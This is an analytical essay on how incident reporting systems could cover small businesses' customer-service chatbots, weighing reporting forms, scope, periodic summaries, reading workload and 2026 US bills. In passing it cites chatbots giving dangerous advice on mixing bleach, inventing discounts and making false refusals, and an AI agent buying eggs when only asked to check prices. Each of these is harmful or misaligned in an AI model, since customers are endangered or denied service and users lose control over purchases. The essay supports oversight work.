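| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near miss if the customer reads the label, harm if she breathes the gas |
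| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary at present |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, if someone needs to ask for the transcript |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A warning to every shop with the same product |

Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. They suggest a separate system for each, as does the National Academies' study of medical errors. In the industries Wei and Heim reviewed, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and voluntary channels cover much of the rest.

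Near misses belong in a learning system partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for each harmful event. Nobody knows whether chatbots have similar ratios.

Voluntary reporting has an uneven record. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied it, only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways, because developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical details. Small shops would probably take part even less, since many owners would never hear of the system.

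Mandatory reporting can change companies' behaviour as well as produce data. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. If a reporting duty copied the exemptions for customer service bots in American chatbot laws, companies could use them in a similar way to avoid reporting.

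All nine industries can cause deaths, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the burden of reporting against its benefits. Their cases show how to build a reporting system that works, but not whether one would be worthwhile for a bot that answers questions about returns.

### Which fields a shop could fill in

Sidhu and colleagues offer a ready-made form. A business would send an initial report with what it knows, then follow-up and final reports under the same incident number. This is how the shop's owner would probably fare with it:

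| Field | Required? | Could the owner fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's name, affiliation and role | Yes | Yes |
| Start, detection and end dates | Yes, but "unknown" is an option | Yes |
| What the system did | No | Yes, with the transcript |
| Model name and version | Yes | Usually only with the vendor's help |
| Intended use | Yes | Yes, by ticking "Conversational AI" |
| Autonomy, connected tools, safeguards, architecture | No | Mostly not |
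| People affected, effect on them, type of harm | Yes | Yes, for customers who complained |
| Number of people affected | No | Only by searching the transcripts |
| Suspected causes | Yes | Yes, because "unknown" is an option |

She could complete most of this in half an hour, but she wouldn't know the model's name or version. Neither field has an "unknown" option, although Sidhu and colleagues want initial reports to allow for uncertainty. A vendor could solve this by printing both on every transcript.

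The form also handles near misses badly, because it requires a type of harm and a description of the effect on people. It has no field for exposure, such as how many customers asked the same question. It requires reporters' full names but not their contact details, so they can't report anonymously, and there may still be no way to contact them.

Sidhu and colleagues add 20 guidelines for monitoring. A business should record inputs, outputs and the model version, keep a dated log of every change to the system, and readjust its alerts after a model update. Software may merge duplicate alerts, but it must never suppress the most serious ones. The guidelines scale with risk, so a shop would have less to do than a hospital. The shop's owner could set up an address for complaints and write a dated note whenever she uploads a new returns policy. The vendor should handle tamper-evident logs and targets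 for detection time.

Even a complete report from the shop may not reveal the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer support agent that looks up a user's order history before giving advice. When too many requests overload the connection, the agent can't see the orders and gives generic advice. The shop's transcript would show only a poor answer, while the failed lookup would be in the vendor's activity log. The paper therefore distinguishes between what a report should contain and what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. This would make reporting easier for a shop, which could send the transcript and leave the technical records with the vendor.

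### The dispute over scope

Sidhu and colleagues describe an open disagreement about how much companies should have to report. Some researchers want to require reports of every incident and near miss, whatever the severity. One reason is that some harms look insignificant on their own but become severe when added together, for which Sidhu and colleagues cite *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The €11,760 in delivery charges that the furniture shop wrongly kept is a small example.

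The opposing argument is that too many reports make the important ones hard to find. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 American reporting systems and recommends starting with a narrow list of severe events. It argues that broad criteria produce poor data, overwhelm agencies and discourage companies from cooperating. Under its proposal, core AI developers would have to report, downstream businesses and users could report voluntarily, and regulators would widen the criteria later if the evidence justified it. Funding is part of the concern, since the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

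The two camps partly agree. Dixon and Frase also warn that too many reports could overwhelm the system, so they leave out general issues and hypothetical risks. Gailmard and colleagues also want reports of lesser harms, as long as they are voluntary. The camps still disagree about whether reporting near misses and small losses should be compulsory.

The evidence about participation favours mandatory reporting. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a reporting programme of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A purely voluntary channel for small harms would mainly receive reports from unusually conscientious businesses and unusually angry customers, so its totals would be weak evidence about other businesses and customers. This also weakens the plan to start with a narrow scope and expand it later,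 because a system that receives few reports of small harms produces little evidence for including them.

People who fear too many reports assume that each event needs its own report and a person to read it. Medicine no longer requires a separate report for every event.

### Fast reports and periodic summaries

American rules for prescription drugs set two schedules for reporting side effects. A manufacturer has 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected (not listed on the drug's label). Other side effects go into a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The periodic report includes the company's own analysis, so the regulator doesn't have to find every pattern itself.

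A chatbot vendor could follow the same timetable. If a customer went to hospital after mixing bleach and descaler, the vendor would report it within days. It would report false refusals and invented discounts in a quarterly summary, with the number of conversations and known failures, the main causes and the corrections. The furniture shop's €11,760 would appear there as one error affecting 400 customers.

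The medical rule needs two changes before it would suit chatbots. A drug regulator can let reports of a known serious side effect wait because it accepted that risk when it approved the drug. Nobody approved the advice about bleach, so a second poisoning should be reported as quickly as the first. Periodic reports also become less frequent as a drug ages, which makes sense because the drug doesn't change. A chatbot can change overnight when the vendor switches models, so quarterly reporting should restart after a major update.

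Summaries can also hide problems. Until 2019, the FDA let makers of certain medical devices report known malfunctions in summaries that the public couldn't see. Manufacturers reported thousands of surgical stapler malfunctions this way, and surgeons who checked the public database found only a small fraction of them. A summary system for chatbots would need to publish totals and let the authority request the underlying transcripts.

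### 600,000 small events a year

An invented example shows how much the reporting format affects officials' reading time. Suppose 100,000 businesses with chatbots each discover six minor failures a year, or 600,000 altogether. An official needs ten minutes to read either a report on one failure or a summary from one business. A vendor's summary covers 200 businesses and takes two hours to read. Each official works 1,600 hours a year.

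| Reporting method | Reports a year | Hours of reading | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event separately | 600,000 | 100,000 | 63 |
| Each business, every quarter | 400,000 | 66,667 | 42 |
| Each business, once a year | 100,000 | 16,667 | 10 |
| Each vendor, every quarter | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 |

If every event were reported separately, the number of reports would pass the aviation system's total of two million in three years and four months. Quarterly summaries from each business would cut the number of reports to read by only a third, because each business would send four a year instead of six. Most of the reduction would come from having vendors combine the reports.

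If another 600 reports a year described serious events and arrived in the same pile, ten officials at the authority could read 96,000 reports, or 16% of the total. Without sorting, they would see about 96 of the serious ones. With a separate fast track and two hours for each serious case, a little over three officials could handle all 600 and the vendors' summaries.

Software weakens the argument that a flood of reports would overwhelm officials, though. If a language model screened all the reports, caught 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag 6,540. One official could read those in about 1,100 hours. The model would miss 60 serious cases, but a fast track would also miss any that vendors misjudged as minor.

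Software can't remove the work of filing. At half an hour per event, the businesses would spend 300,000 hours a year on reports, though that is only three hours each, less than many of them spend on their tax returns. A harder problem is that an owner who resents the task may write only "wrong answer, fixed", and neither people nor AI can learn much from 600,000 reports like that.

The totals also assume that businesses take part. If they participated at the same rate as the railways (23 companies out of 800), a voluntary system would receive only about 17,000 reports a year, and the authority would have too few reports rather than too many.

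### Who receives the reports and who can use them

Customers rarely take a complaint to an authority first. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, people with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Dixon and Frase's 2024 scheme excludes complaints made to companies, so it needs a rule requiring businesses to pass them on. Wei and Heim describe layered systems in which each level filters what it receives and sends up whatever others could learn from. In the shop's case, the customer would complain to the owner, the owner would call the vendor and the vendor might add a line to its summary.

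At the top level, a body that can't punish is likely to receive more reports. Wei and Heim attribute much of the success of the aviation reporting system to its being run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. For serious cases, Dixon and Frase want an independent investigation agency like the one for American transport accidents, which finds causes and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. Such an agency might examine a vendor whose bot had given the same medical advice in forty pharmacies, but would have no reason to look into a delivery charge.

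A single address for incident reports would help small businesses most. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, at least 45 federal reporting requirements are spread across 22 agencies.

Fear of lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle to reporting than paperwork. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that companies avoid recording harm because courts can order them to hand over the records. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies'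 liability. This could make a company's product safer, but other vendors would not learn from the incidents.

Legal protection seems to encourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. But protection can hurt victims, who may need the report to prove their case. One compromise is to protect the report but not the transcript, so that a customer like Jake Moffatt could still obtain the chatbot's words. Protection is easier to justify for near misses, which have no victims. Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should punish companies for reporting their own near misses.

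Confidential reporting would suit chatbots better than fully anonymous reporting, because an investigator who can't contact the shop can't ask for the rest of the conversation or find out whether the customer recovered.

### American bills of 2026

Of the government proposals made in 2026, the US House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, comes closest to covering ordinary chatbots. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The committee's summary doesn't limit the programme to powerful models or high-risk uses. Because the programme covers flaws rather than harm, the wrong answer about bleach could qualify before anyone had followed it. NIST would bring companies, researchers and civil society groups together to agree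 on definitions (House Science Committee, 2026).

The bill would not require the shop or its vendor to report anything. It might still be useful if NIST's definitions and form became standard, because vendors could build them into their products and a later law could make them mandatory. McGregor expects the terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

A second bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), followed on 25 June. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and no action beyond referral to a committee. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD* describes a separate proposal for the Defense Department, which would not cover a shop's chatbot.

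Outside Congress, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, that would draw on existing systems for aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of federal reporting who would make it mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, nuclear or similar weapons. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. That would presumably cover another case in the article, in which an AI agent bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices.

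McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already know how to collect them and companies object less. A programme that did this would cover the Salesloft Drift theft from the start. It would cover the bleach answer only once the government had the staff and political support to collect safety incidents too.
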